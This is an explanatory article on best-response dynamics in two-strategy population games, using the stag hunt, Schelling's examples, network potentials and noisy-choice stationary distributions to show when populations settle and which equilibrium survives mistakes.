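# Best-response dynamics with two strategies: when a population converges, and when the result survives noisy choice

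## What are best-response dynamics in a population with two strategies?

Best-response dynamics are models of how behaviour in a population changes as its members adjust to one another. They belong to evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations of agents whose payoffs depend on what the others do. Each agent holds one strategy at a time. Occasionally, an agent observes what everyone else is doing and switches to its best response, the strategy with the highest payoff given that behaviour. Sandholm's survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* lists drivers on a road network and consumers choosing between technological standards among the field's applications.

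Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, gave the model its usual form. They wanted to know which patterns of behaviour people could settle into by trial and error, without knowing the structure of the game beforehand. Their agents choose without error, but research on agents who make mistakes developed in the same period. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, defined stability for systems under random disturbance. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, then asked which of several equilibria a population ends up in when its members occasionally make mistakes.

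### The population state and the threshold

In a population with two strategies, every agent plays either A or B. The population state x is the share of agents currently playing A, so x = 0 when everyone plays B and x = 1 when everyone plays A. A population game is a rule that gives the payoff to each strategy at each state. An agent's payoff therefore depends on its own strategy and the share of agents playing A, not on which agents play A.

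A common way to get such a game is to match agents at random to play a two-player game. The table gives the payoff to the agent who chooses the row.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | a | b |
| Agent plays B | c | d |

An agent who plays A meets another A-player with probability x and a B-player with probability 1 − x, and so earns ax + b(1 − x) on average. Playing B earns cx + d(1 − x). The difference between the two is the payoff advantage of A:

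D(x) = (a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x)

The best response is A wherever D(x) is positive and B wherever it is negative. Both brackets have a plain meaning. When everyone else plays A, an agent gains *a* − *c* by playing A too; when everyone else plays B, an agent gains *d* − *b* by playing B too. (Either gain can be negative.) The threshold x* is the state at which the strategies pay the same. Setting D(x) to zero gives (a − c)x = (d − b)(1 − x), and solving for x gives

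x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The formula depends only on the payoff differences within each column. Raising *a* and *c* by the same amount would make every agent better off whenever a partner played A, but it would not change anyone's best response.

Payoffs need not come from meetings in pairs. On Sandholm's road network, the payoff to a route is the negative of its total delay, and delay usually rises faster and faster as traffic builds up. The payoffs are curved, but two separate roads still have at most one threshold, because every driver who switches slows the road they join and speeds up the road they leave. In a game where the advantage of A rises over some states and falls over others, the two strategies can have equal payoffs at more than one state, so there may be several thresholds. With a two-player table, D is a straight line, so there is at most one threshold.

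### Three kinds of game

Since D is a straight line, its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine what kind of game the population is playing. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, went through the possibilities by plotting the payoff from each choice against the number of people who make it. Most of the everyday cases below are Schelling's.

If D has the same sign at both ends, one strategy always has the higher payoff and there is no threshold. For example, a fishing boat earns more by ignoring the catch limit, however many other boats respect it. Best responses therefore lead every boat to overfish, even though all may end up worse off than if they had all kept to the limit.

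If D is negative at x = 0 and positive at x = 1, the game is a coordination game, in which each strategy gives the higher payoff when enough others play it. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Schelling gives another example, in which a person may prefer to carry a visible weapon if everyone else is armed, but not otherwise.

If D is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, each strategy is the better choice when few others play it, and the game is an anti-coordination game. One example is choosing between two highways that connect the same towns, because each driver who takes one reduces traffic on the other. Another is deciding whether to carry a tow cable in your car. A rescue takes two cars but only one cable, so a cable is worth buying when few other drivers carry one, but not when most do.

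The story alone is not enough to classify the game. Suppose one of the two highways is slower when empty than the other is when full. Each driver still relieves one road by taking the other, but D never changes sign, and everybody takes the faster road.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by switching alone. A coordination game has three: everyone on A, everyone on B, and the threshold, where all agents are indifferent. Gilboa and Matsui give a reason to doubt that a population would stay at the threshold. If behaviour drifts a little towards one strategy and agents notice, that strategy gives the higher payoff and others switch to it. In an anti-coordination game, the same drift gives the growing strategy the lower payoff, so best responses move the population back towards the threshold.

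### The stag hunt

The stag hunt, the coordination game that economists and philosophers use most to study this problem, takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep to the task, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. The deer is worth much more. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat. Both do best if both row, and if one does not row, it makes no difference whether the other does.

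In Sandholm's version, Hare has a payoff of 2 whatever the partner does, while Stag has a payoff of 3 if the partner also plays Stag and 0 otherwise. With Stag as strategy A, this means *a* = 3, *b* = 0 and *c* = *d* = 2. Stag's average payoff is therefore 3x, its advantage over Hare is D(x) = 3x − 2, and the threshold is x* = 2/3.

Let the population have 101 agents. Each agent then faces exactly 100 others, and if k of them play Stag, Stag pays 3k/100.

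| Others playing Stag (of 100) | Stag pays | Hare pays | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Hare |
| 50 | 1.50 | 2 | Hare |
| 66 | 1.98 | 2 | Hare |
| 67 | 2.01 | 2 | Stag |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | Stag |

No whole number k makes the payoffs equal, so no agent is ever indifferent and the model needs no rule for ties. Agents do not count themselves, so a Stag player always faces one fewer Stag player than a Hare player does. All 101 agents have the same best response except when exactly 67 of them play Stag. Each Stag player then faces 66 others playing Stag and would do better with Hare, while each of the 34 Hare players faces 67 and would do better with Stag.

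Stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that everyone earns more when all play Stag (3 each) than when all play Hare (2 each). Hare is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the best response over the larger range of population states, here whenever less than 2/3 of the population plays Stag. An agent who has no idea what a partner will do, and gives the two strategies even odds, expects 1.5 from Stag and 2 from Hare.

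In the general table, B is risk-dominant when *d* − *b* exceeds *a* − *c*, which puts the threshold above one half. In the stag hunt, *d* − *b* is 2 and *a* − *c* is 1, so an agent who switches to Stag while all the others play Hare loses 2, and one who switches to Hare while all the others play Stag loses 1.

Both notions come from Harsanyi and Selten's theory of how to choose among equilibria, developed in *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games* (1984). They held that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead.

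Payoff dominance has no direct role in best-response dynamics. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs against a Stag player leaves 1 for Stag and 0 for Hare. Each agent now earns 2 if everyone plays Hare and 1 if everyone plays Stag, so Hare replaces Stag as the payoff-dominant strategy. But the advantage of Stag is still 3x − 2 and the threshold is still 2/3, so every agent chooses as before at every state. This is because agents compare the payoffs of the two strategies at the current state, while payoff dominance compares a population that all plays Stag with one that all plays Hare.

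The two criteria often agree. If Hare's payoff in the original game were 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 1/3 and Stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

### One revision, and what it assumes

Under random scheduling, one randomly chosen agent out of 101 updates at each step. That agent compares the payoffs of the two strategies against the other 100 agents and takes the better one, while everyone else keeps their current strategy. The number of Stag players therefore changes by at most one per step.

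Suppose 60 agents play Stag and 41 play Hare. With probability 60/101, the draw picks a Stag player, who faces 59 others on Stag, compares a payoff of 1.77 from Stag with 2 from Hare, and switches to Hare. With probability 41/101, it picks a Hare player, who faces 60 on Stag, compares 1.80 with 2, and stays. Sandholm describes the same process by giving each agent an alarm clock that rings at random moments, when the agent may revise. All the clocks ring at the same average rate, so the next to ring is equally likely to be anyone's, as in a random draw. Other schedules, such as simultaneous revision, in which all agents move at once, can change where the population goes.

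The agents in this model are myopic, meaning they compare payoffs only at the current state. Suppose 66 agents play Stag and the draw picks one of the 35 Hare players. Stag would pay this agent 1.98, which is 0.02 less than Hare, so the agent keeps playing Hare. A forward-looking agent might accept the loss, because with 67 agents on Stag each of the other 34 Hare players would do better by switching, and the population might then reach the state where everyone earns 3.

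For the same reason, agents do not anticipate one another's moves or try to influence them. Gilboa and Matsui justify this by the population's size and anonymity. Like a buyer facing a market price, an agent in a large population can ignore the effect of its own choice and need not fear retaliation. With 101 agents, this justification is good but not perfect. One agent's switch changes everyone else's payoff from Stag by only 0.03, but at the threshold that is enough to reverse others' best response, as the case of the 66 shows.

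Agents also see the whole population, since k counts all 100 others. Schelling makes much the same assumption and warns that it is a special case, and often an especially easy one. People can see how many cars have snow tyres, for example, but not who has been vaccinated. Agents in Gilboa and Matsui's own model see the population slightly less accurately than those in the stag hunt above, because each responds to a state that is close to the true one but may differ from it. The model also assumes that all agents have the same payoffs and that there is no penalty for switching strategies.

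We can now ask whether the population reaches a state in which everyone plays the same strategy and, separately, whether it stays there when choices are noisy, meaning that agents sometimes fail to choose the best response.

The answer to the first question can depend on where the population starts. If all 101 agents play Stag, or all play Hare, no agent has a reason to switch, so agents who never err can stay in either state forever. The second question needs a different kind of answer, because if any agent may err at any step, a population can leave every state it enters, and "staying" can only mean spending most of its time there.

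## Does the population settle when agents revise one at a time in random order?

If all agents play the same two-strategy game and nobody makes mistakes, a population whose agents revise one at a time in random order eventually reaches a state in which no agent gains by switching, and it stays there. Depending on the game, everyone ends up on one strategy or the population stops at a mixture. The population may never settle if agents revise simultaneously, or if some agents like to follow the crowd and others like to avoid it.

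### When one strategy always pays more

In Schelling's fishing example, a boat earns more by ignoring the catch limit, whatever the others do. A boat that gets the chance to revise therefore ignores the limit and never has a reason to change back. The population settles once every boat that started out respecting the limit has had a chance to revise.

Suppose all 101 boats start that way. The first draw is certain to find a boat that will switch, but later draws increasingly pick boats that have already switched, and then nothing happens. If m boats still respect the limit, a draw finds one of them with probability m/101, so the next switch takes 101/m draws on average. Adding up these waits, from m = 101 down to m = 1, gives the expected number of draws:

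101 × (1/101 + 1/100 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 525

The sum in brackets is the 101st harmonic number, about 5.20. For N agents, the expected number of draws is N times the N-th harmonic number. Much of the wait comes at the end, since the first 50 boats take about 69 draws in total on average, while the last boat alone takes 101.

In the version of the model with alarm clocks, each agent's clock rings once in every 101 draws on average, so 525 draws amount to about 5.2 rings per agent. This figure is the harmonic number of the population size N, which grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N. A population of a million would need about 14 rings per agent.

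### When the starting state decides

In a coordination game, the best response depends on the state, but in the stag hunt it almost never changes while the population is moving. Suppose 68 of the 101 agents play Stag. Each Stag player faces 67 others playing Stag and stays, while each Hare player faces 68 and switches when drawn to revise. Every switch adds a Stag player, which makes Stag even more attractive, so all agents end up playing Stag.

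Now suppose 66 agents play Stag. A Stag player faces 65 others on Stag and switches to Hare. A Hare player faces 66, one fewer than needed to make Stag the better choice, and stays. Each switch strengthens the incentive to play Hare, so everyone ends up on Hare and earns 2. With two more of the 101 agents on Stag at the start, everyone would have ended up on Stag and earned 3.

Stag and Hare players have different best responses only when exactly 67 of the 101 agents play Stag, and every agent would then gain by switching. If the first agent drawn is one of the 34 Hare players, the number of Stag players rises to 68 and the population ends on Stag. Otherwise it falls to 66 and the population ends on Hare. The population therefore ends on Stag with probability 34/101, or about 34% of the time, and on Hare about 66% of the time.

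Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, proved in general that when everyone interacts with everyone, the whole population always ends up on the strategy whose initial share exceeds the share it needs to be the best response. Apart from the knife-edge case, each agent makes its final choice the first time it revises, as the fishing boats do, so the same sum gives the waiting time. Starting from 68 Stag players, all 33 Hare players must be drawn at least once, which takes about 413 draws on average. Starting from 66, all 66 Stag players must be drawn, which takes about 482.

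Blume also made the starting state random. If each of the 101 agents tosses a fair coin to choose between Stag and Hare at the start, the population ends on Stag only about once in 2,300 runs, because the tosses rarely produce 67 or more Stag players. If each agent instead starts on Stag with probability 3/4, the population ends on Stag about 97% of the time. As the population grows, the chance of ending on Stag goes to 0 if the initial probability of Stag is below the threshold and to 1 if it is above.

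### When the population stops at a mixture

Schelling's tow cables are an example of an anti-coordination game. Suppose a cable is worth its price only when 66 or fewer of the 100 other drivers carry one. The threshold is then 2/3, as in the stag hunt, but a cable is the better choice below it and the worse choice above it.

If 66 drivers carry a cable, each of the 35 others sees 66 cables and will buy one when drawn to revise. If 68 carry one, each of them sees 67 others with a cable and will give theirs up when drawn. If 67 carry one, each carrier sees 66 others with a cable and keeps theirs, while each of the remaining drivers sees 67 and does not buy one. So 67 is the only number of carriers at which no driver would switch, whereas every agent in the stag hunt would switch at 67.

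The order of the draws determines which drivers end up with cables, but not how many. The population also settles faster than in the fishing example, because it never has to wait for the last few drivers to be drawn. Starting with no cables, it takes about 109 draws on average until 67 drivers have them.

The resting state is more secure than the mixed equilibrium of an idealised infinite population. In the cable game with 101 drivers, every driver would lose by changing at 67. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, discuss the mixed equilibrium of Hawk–Dove, an anti-coordination game in which agents either fight over a resource or yield. The two strategies have equal payoffs at that equilibrium, and a slightly higher share of Hawks makes Dove strictly better. Sun and Guo conclude that a small error in measuring the population state can overturn the prediction.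 If the population keeps adjusting, though, the same sensitivity brings it back after a disturbance.

Convergence depends on agents leaving themselves out of the count. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) describes three agents who each switch to whichever of two colours is less common, counting their own. If one is Blue and two are Red, a Red agent who is drawn turns Blue. Red is then rarer, so a Blue agent who is drawn turns Red. The three never settle, whatever the order of the draws. If they counted only the other two, a Red agent in the first state would see one agent of each colour and have no reason to switch.

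### When everyone revises at once

When all agents revise simultaneously, they respond to the same state without seeing each other's switches. This mostly speeds up convergence in the stag hunt, but it prevents the population from settling in the cable game.

| Game and starting state | Random scheduling | Simultaneous revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 66 on Stag | All Hare | All Hare after one round |
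| Stag hunt, 67 on Stag | All Stag with probability 34/101, otherwise all Hare | All Hare after two rounds |
| Stag hunt, 68 on Stag | All Stag | All Stag after one round |
| Cables, 67 carriers | No change | No change |
| Cables, any other number | 67 carriers | Everyone, no one, everyone, for ever |

If everyone revises at once, starting with 67 players on Stag and 34 on Hare, all the Stag players switch to Hare and all the Hare players switch to Stag. That leaves 34 on Stag, which is far too few, so everyone chooses Hare in the next round and the population can no longer end on Stag. In the cable game, if no one has a cable, everyone buys one. Each driver then sees that the other 100 have cables and gives up their own, which returns the population to where it started.

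Coordination games can also cycle in this way when agents respond only to their neighbours. For example, suppose 100 agents are arranged in a ring, alternating between Stag and Hare, and each plays the stag hunt with the two agents next to it. Both neighbours of each agent play the other strategy, so every agent does better by switching to match them. If all switch at once, the ring still alternates, so they all switch again in the next round.

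Dense random networks behave differently from the ring. In *Best response dynamics on random graphs*, Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2022) linked pairs of agents at random, gave each agent a starting strategy by tossing a fair coin, and had everyone revise together. They proved that if the typical number of neighbours is at least of the order of the square root of the population size, then with high probability all agents play the same strategy after at most four rounds. In the stag hunt one round is enough, because close to half of each agent's neighbours start on Stag and an agent needs two thirds to choose it. The theorem also covers anti-coordination games, where agents who all play the same strategy all switch in the next round, so the population becomes unanimous without settling.

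### Why single moves lead to rest

The cases so far have one shared threshold and, except for the ring, a population in which everyone meets everyone. Convergence under random scheduling holds much more widely. Suppose the population is a network, with an edge between any two agents who play each other. Agent i has dᵢ neighbours, of whom nᵢ currently play A, and its own threshold θᵢ between 0 and 1. It is a coordinator if it chooses A when nᵢ > θᵢdᵢ, chooses B when nᵢ < θᵢdᵢ, and keeps its current strategy when the two are equal. In the stag hunt with full mixing, every agent has dᵢ = 100 and θᵢ = 2/3.

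Give each state of the network a score:

P = (number of edges joining two A-players) − (sum of θᵢdᵢ over all A-players)

Suppose agent i switches from B to A while everyone else stays put. The number of edges joining two A-players rises by nᵢ, one for each neighbour who already plays A, and the sum rises by θᵢdᵢ. So P changes by nᵢ − θᵢdᵢ, which is positive because an agent switches to A only when nᵢ is greater than θᵢdᵢ. If agent i switches from A to B, P changes by θᵢdᵢ − nᵢ, which is also positive because an agent switches to B only when nᵢ is less than θᵢdᵢ.

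Every switch therefore raises P, so the population can never return to a state it has left. A finite population has finitely many states, so the switching must eventually stop. With random order, any agent who would gain by switching is certain to be drawn eventually, so the switching stops only when no agent would gain.

Game theorists call a score like P a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. With full mixing and k agents on Stag, the potential of the stag hunt is k(k − 1)/2 − 200k/3. It is 0 when all play Hare, about −1,717 when all play Stag, and lowest, at about −2,256, when k = 67. Agents who never err switch only when doing so raises the potential, so a population that starts below 67 ends with all playing Hare, and one that starts above 67 ends with all playing Stag. All Hare has the higher potential, but that affects where the population ends up only when agents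 make mistakes.

The potential also limits the number of switches. When every threshold is 2/3, an edge between two Hare players adds 0 to P, an edge between two Stag players adds −1/3, and an edge between unlike players adds −2/3. On a network with E edges, P therefore lies between −2E/3 and 0. Each switch raises P by at least 1/3, so the population can make at most 2E switches before it settles. The ring of 100 agents has 100 edges, so it can make at most 200 switches.

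The alternating ring also shows why the proof fails under simultaneous revision. Every edge joins unlike players, so P is at its minimum. If its neighbours kept their strategies, a Hare player would raise P by 2/3 by switching, and a Stag player would raise it by 4/3. But when all 100 agents switch together, every edge still joins unlike players, so P does not change.

This kind of failure is typical in two-player potential games with randomly drawn scores and many possible actions. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that two players who revise together in such games almost always end up alternating between two states. In each state, one player plays their part of one equilibrium while the other plays their part of a different one. The same thing happens when two drivers meet on a narrow road, both swerve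 to the same side, and then both swerve back. With three or more players and many actions, simultaneous revision usually reached an equilibrium in the paper's simulations.

In a network of coordinators, simultaneous revision can do no worse than alternate between two states. To see why, let xᵢ(r) be 1 if agent i plays A in round r and 0 otherwise, and build a new score, Q, from two successive rounds:

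Q(r) = (sum of xᵢ(r)xⱼ(r − 1) over all ordered pairs of neighbours) − (sum of θᵢdᵢ[xᵢ(r) + xᵢ(r − 1)] over all agents)

Subtracting one round's score from the next, most terms cancel and leave

Q(r + 1) − Q(r) = sum over all agents of [xᵢ(r + 1) − xᵢ(r − 1)] × [nᵢ(r) − θᵢdᵢ]

The second bracket is positive exactly when agent i chooses A for round r + 1, so no term in the sum is negative. Leaving ties aside, a term is positive whenever an agent's strategy differs from the one it played two rounds earlier. Q cannot rise forever, so eventually every agent plays what it played two rounds before, and the population has either stopped or is alternating between two states. The same argument works for anti-coordinators with all the signs reversed, which is why the cable population alternates between two states.

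### How far the result extends

An anti-coordinator chooses A when nᵢ is below θᵢdᵢ. When anti-coordinators revise one at a time, each switch raises −P, so −P is a potential. A network made up entirely of anti-coordinators therefore also settles, whatever its structure and however much the thresholds differ.

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that a population of only coordinators or only anti-coordinators reaches an equilibrium with probability one, on any network and with any distribution of thresholds. The result also holds when revisions are partly synchronous. They conclude that irregular networks, differences between agents and some overlap in timing are not enough to cause endless cycles, which must come from something else, such as imitation or a mixture of the two types.

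The theorem guarantees that every agent will be satisfied, but agents on a network may still play different strategies. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, counted the resting states on a chain of hubs, each with its own leaves (agents with no other neighbour). A leaf copies its hub. A hub with enough leaves is satisfied playing the same strategy as its leaves, even if both neighbouring hubs play the other one, so each hub can settle on either strategy independently of the others. With the stag hunt's payoffs and five leaves per hub (six at the two ends), a chain of ten hubs has 62 agents and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resting states. All agents play the same strategy in only two of these.

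Xia and colleagues also used simulations to measure how long populations take to settle. In networks with a longer average path between two agents, coordinators took longer to settle and anti-coordinators took less time.

For coordinators, convergence can be proved without a potential. Suppose that, from any state, the draws first pick only B-players who would gain from A, until none are left. Each switch to A makes A more attractive to the others, so no one who has switched wants to switch back. Suppose the draws then pick only A-players who would gain from B, until none are left. These switches make A less attractive, so no B-player wants to switch to A. Everyone is therefore satisfied within 2N draws. Random draws have a small but fixed positive chance of producing this sequence in every stretch of 2N draws, so they are certain to produce it eventually.

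Sakhaei and colleagues proved a more general version, for any number of strategies, by giving one fixed order of draws that settles any population of coordinators from any starting state. For three agents the order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. This kind of proof covers some populations that the potential cannot. P counts each edge equally for the agents at both ends, whereas this proof works even if one agent responds to another who does not respond in return. However, it shows only that random draws will bring the population to rest, and some other order might not.

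### Mixing those who follow with those who avoid

The smallest population that never settles has two agents, one who wants to match the other and one who wants to differ. If both play A, the second switches to B, the first follows, the second switches back to A, and the cycle continues. In every state exactly one agent wants to switch, so they never settle, whatever the order of revision. No potential function exists, because it would have to score matching above differing for the first agent and below it for the second.

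Such cycles can also persist in a larger population where each agent sees how many of the others play A. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (Ramazi and Roohi, 2022) gives an example with 42 agents, 31 coordinators and 11 anti-coordinators, whose thresholds vary. Seven agents settle on A for good and 26 settle on B. The other nine keep changing, and the number of A-players moves between 7 and 12 forever. The population can pass through the following loop, in which the anti-coordinator chooses A if at most 9 others do and the coordinator chooses A if at least 10 others do.

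| A-players before the draw | Agent drawn | Others playing A | Switches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Anti-coordinator on B | 9 | A |
| 10 | Coordinator on B | 10 | A |
| 11 | Anti-coordinator on A | 10 | B |
| 10 | Coordinator on A | 9 | B |

After the fourth draw there are 9 A-players again. Other draws change the path, but none leads to an equilibrium. The example doesn't depend on mistakes or on who is next to whom. The same 42 agents also have an equilibrium and a second range of states in which they can fluctuate forever. Whether this population settles therefore depends on where it starts, and in populations of this kind it can also depend on the order of the draws.

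In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) allow every agent on a network to have its own payoff table. Each agent is then a coordinator, an anti-coordinator or stubborn, meaning that one strategy always gives it a higher payoff. These types apply Schelling's three kinds of game to single agents. They show that differences in thresholds add nothing fundamental, because a coordinator with any threshold behaves like one who follows the simple majority and has some extra stubborn neighbours. For example, a stag hunter with three neighbours switches to Stag only if all three play it. If two do, the payoffs tie and the hunter keeps its current strategy. With an added neighbour who always plays Hare, the hunter behaves the same way by following the majority of the four.

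An equilibrium exists if no edge joins a coordinator to an anti-coordinator, since each group then has its own potential function. One also exists if the coordinators are linked closely enough to one another to all keep the same strategy whatever the anti-coordinators do. The anti-coordinators then adjust as if the coordinators were stubborn.

Without such conditions, an equilibrium is unlikely in a large network. Cao and colleagues found a four-agent piece of network that rules one out. An anti-coordinator's only neighbours are one stubborn agent on each strategy and a coordinator who has no other neighbours. The stubborn agents cancel out, so the anti-coordinator and the coordinator respond only to each other and keep switching, as in the two-agent example. If all the types are scattered at random over a large sparse network, it will almost surely contain such a piece and so have no equilibrium.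 But one pair that never settles is enough to rule out an equilibrium, even if almost everyone else has stopped switching.

To find out whether the whole population oscillates, Cao and colleagues approximated its behaviour with differential equations for the share of each type playing each strategy. In these equations, lasting oscillation requires the number of edges between coordinators and anti-coordinators to exceed twice the square root of the product of the numbers of edges within the two groups. For example, if there are 1,000 edges among coordinators and 1,000 among anti-coordinators, more than 2,000 must run between the groups. Their simulations of 1,000 agents with an average of 16 neighbours mostly followed the equations. The errors grew when thresholds varied widely, and near the points where the equations switch from one kind of behaviour to another.

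### Random order against a fixed order

Drawing agents at random is slower than going through them in a fixed order. In the fishing example, a fixed order reaches all 101 boats in 101 turns, while random draws take 525 turns on average. In general, though, a fixed order is far more likely to get stuck.

Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, compared random and fixed orders of revision. They drew all payoffs independently at random, which made every pattern of best responses equally likely, and asked how often the players would reach a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which each player sticks to a single strategy. About 63% of large games have at least one. When each player has two strategies and an equilibrium exists, the chance of reaching one goes to 1 with a random order as the number of players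 grows, but to 0 with a fixed order. For 101 players with two strategies each, the upper bound on the chance with a fixed order is below one in 200 billion.

When players revise in a fixed order, they cannot escape a loop. Once they return to the same state with the same player about to move, play repeats forever. Under a random order, a different player may move the next time they reach that state, and that move may lead out of the loop. Heinrich and colleagues illustrate this with three players who have two strategies each. From one particular starting state, the repeating order 1, 2, 3 keeps them cycling through four states forever, while random draws eventually bring them to the game's only equilibrium.

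Heinrich and colleagues could rely on a proof for random order only in games with two strategies. They conjectured that the result also holds with more strategies and at least three players, and their simulations supported this. According to Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, Johnston and colleagues (2023) have since proved that in large random games with a pure equilibrium, some sequence of single best responses leads to it from any other state, with high probability as the number of strategies grows. When such a sequence exists from every state, random draws are certain to reach an equilibrium eventually. With two players, the order doesn't affect whether they converge. Drawing the same player twice in a row changes nothing, so the players go through the same states as they would by taking turns, about half as fast.

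A game with random payoffs has almost none of the structure of a stag hunt, in which all agents have the same payoffs and care only about how many others play Stag. That structure makes the stag hunt a potential game, so best responses cannot loop when agents move one at a time. The population therefore settles under any order that gives a turn to each agent who would gain from switching. The order can still decide which equilibrium the population reaches, as it does when 67 agents start by playing Stag.

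Even in the stag hunt, the guarantee that the population settles depends on players revising one at a time. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) proves that whenever best responses are unique and a game has at least two pure equilibria, some schedule can keep the players switching for ever. The stag hunt meets both conditions. For example, if 67 players are on Stag, and one Stag player and one Hare player revise together at every step, both switch each time and the number on Stag stays at 67.

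## What does a small chance of mistakes change?

If agents sometimes choose the wrong strategy, the population never settles permanently in one state, because it can eventually move from any state to any other. The share of time it spends in each state can still converge. In a coordination game, these long-run shares do not depend on where the population starts. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the state where everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy. In the stag hunt, that strategy is Hare, and the result holds even if everyone starts by playing Stag. In games where one strategy always pays more, and in anti-coordination games, mistakes only make the population fluctuate near the outcome it would reach through best responses alone.

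### Choosing wrongly at a fixed rate

Under the uniform-mistake rule, a revising agent takes the best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two strategies by tossing a fair coin. Half of the tosses land on the best response, so the agent chooses wrongly with probability ε/2. Sandholm, who calls the rule "best response with mutations", uses ε = 0.10, which makes 5% of choices wrong. The examples below also use ε = 0.10 unless they give another value.

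The chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much payoff the player loses by it. A Hare player who faces 66 Stag players loses 0.02 by choosing Stag, and one who faces none loses 2, but each makes the mistake 5% of the time. Under other rules, such as the logit rule, the mistake that loses 2 is rarer.

The population can now leave All-Hare. Within 101 draws, it can move from any state to any other if the right agents are drawn and each makes the right choice. Each draw picks a given agent with probability 1/101, and that agent makes a given choice with probability at least 0.05, so a suitable sequence has a probability of at least (0.05/101)¹⁰¹, or about 10⁻³³⁴. This chance is tiny, but it recurs in every stretch of 101 draws, so over an unlimited horizon the population is certain to visit every state again and again.

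### How the time divides between states

The stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time that the population spends in each state. When every state can lead to every other, this distribution is unique and does not depend on the starting state. It also gives the probability that the population is in each state at a date far in the future.

In most models, finding the stationary distribution means solving one equation for every state, all at once. With two strategies and random scheduling, there is a shortcut. Let m be the number of Stag players and μ(m) the share of time the population spends with m of them. Since m changes by at most one per step, a population that has moved from 10 Stag players to 11 cannot make that move again until it has gone back from 11 to 10. The numbers of moves in the two directions never differ by more than one, so in the long run they are equally frequent:

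μ(10) × (probability of moving from 10 to 11) = μ(11) × (probability of moving from 11 to 10)

To move up, the draw must pick one of the 91 Hare players, and that agent must choose wrongly, which gives 91/101 × 0.05. To move down, it must pick one of the 11 Stag players, and that agent must choose correctly, which gives 11/101 × 0.95. Dividing one by the other gives

μ(11)/μ(10) = (91/11) × (0.05/0.95) = (91/11) × (1/19) ≈ 0.44

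The same reasoning works for every pair of neighbouring states. A Hare player in state m and a Stag player in state m + 1 both face m Stag players, so they have the same best response. Up to m = 66 it is Hare, and moving up takes a mistake. From m = 67 it is Stag, and moving down takes a mistake. Therefore

μ(m + 1)/μ(m) = (101 − m)/(m + 1) × 1/19 when m is 66 or less

μ(m + 1)/μ(m) = (101 − m)/(m + 1) × 19 when m is 67 or more

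Multiplying these ratios, starting from m = 0, gives the weight of any state relative to all-Hare. The first fractions multiply to "101 choose m", the number of ways to pick which m agents play Stag. The remaining factors are 1/19 for each of the first 67 steps and 19 for each later step. Sandholm proves a product formula of this kind for every two-strategy game and every choice rule that always gives both strategies a positive probability.

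### Sixty-seven mistakes against thirty-four

| Stag players (of 101) | Time spent there, relative to all-Hare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 67 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 101 | 6 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The distribution has two peaks, one near each end, and the low point between them is at the threshold. The peak at the Stag end is too low to see on a graph. All 101 agents can play Stag in only one way, and the same is true of Hare, so the counting factor cancels when we compare those two states. The probability of all Stag divided by the probability of all Hare is (1/19)⁶⁷ × 19³⁴ = (1/19)³³, or about 10⁻⁴².

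Each exponent is a number of mistakes. If everyone plays Hare, 67 agents must choose wrongly before any Hare player would do better with Stag. If everyone plays Stag, only 34 must choose wrongly before the Stag players would do better with Hare. Leaving all-Hare therefore takes 33 more mistakes than leaving all-Stag, and each extra mistake makes it 19 times less likely.

Mistakes also keep the population from staying in the all-Hare state. When each agent chooses wrongly 5% of the time, about five of the 101 play Stag at a typical moment. Exactly five play Stag about 18% of the time, 12 or fewer do 99.8% of the time, and none do only 0.6% of the time. Sandholm's computed distribution for 100 agents matches this, with nearly all its weight on states where 88 to 100 agents play Hare.

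A population on Stag may still stay there for a long time. Above the threshold, 95% of revising agents choose Stag, so the share of Stag players drifts towards 95%. Below it, the share drifts towards 5%. Sandholm shows that a large population follows this drift closely over any fixed span of time, and the starting state then determines which end it stays near. The stationary distribution describes a horizon long enough for the population to have switched between the ends many times, which can be very long.

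### When mistakes become rare

The population is in the predicted state, all-Hare, only 0.6% of the time, but that share grows as mistakes become rarer.

| Chance of a wrong choice | Share of time at all-Hare | Time at all-Stag, relative to all-Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | about 10⁻⁴² |
| 1% | 36% | about 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 10⁻¹³² |

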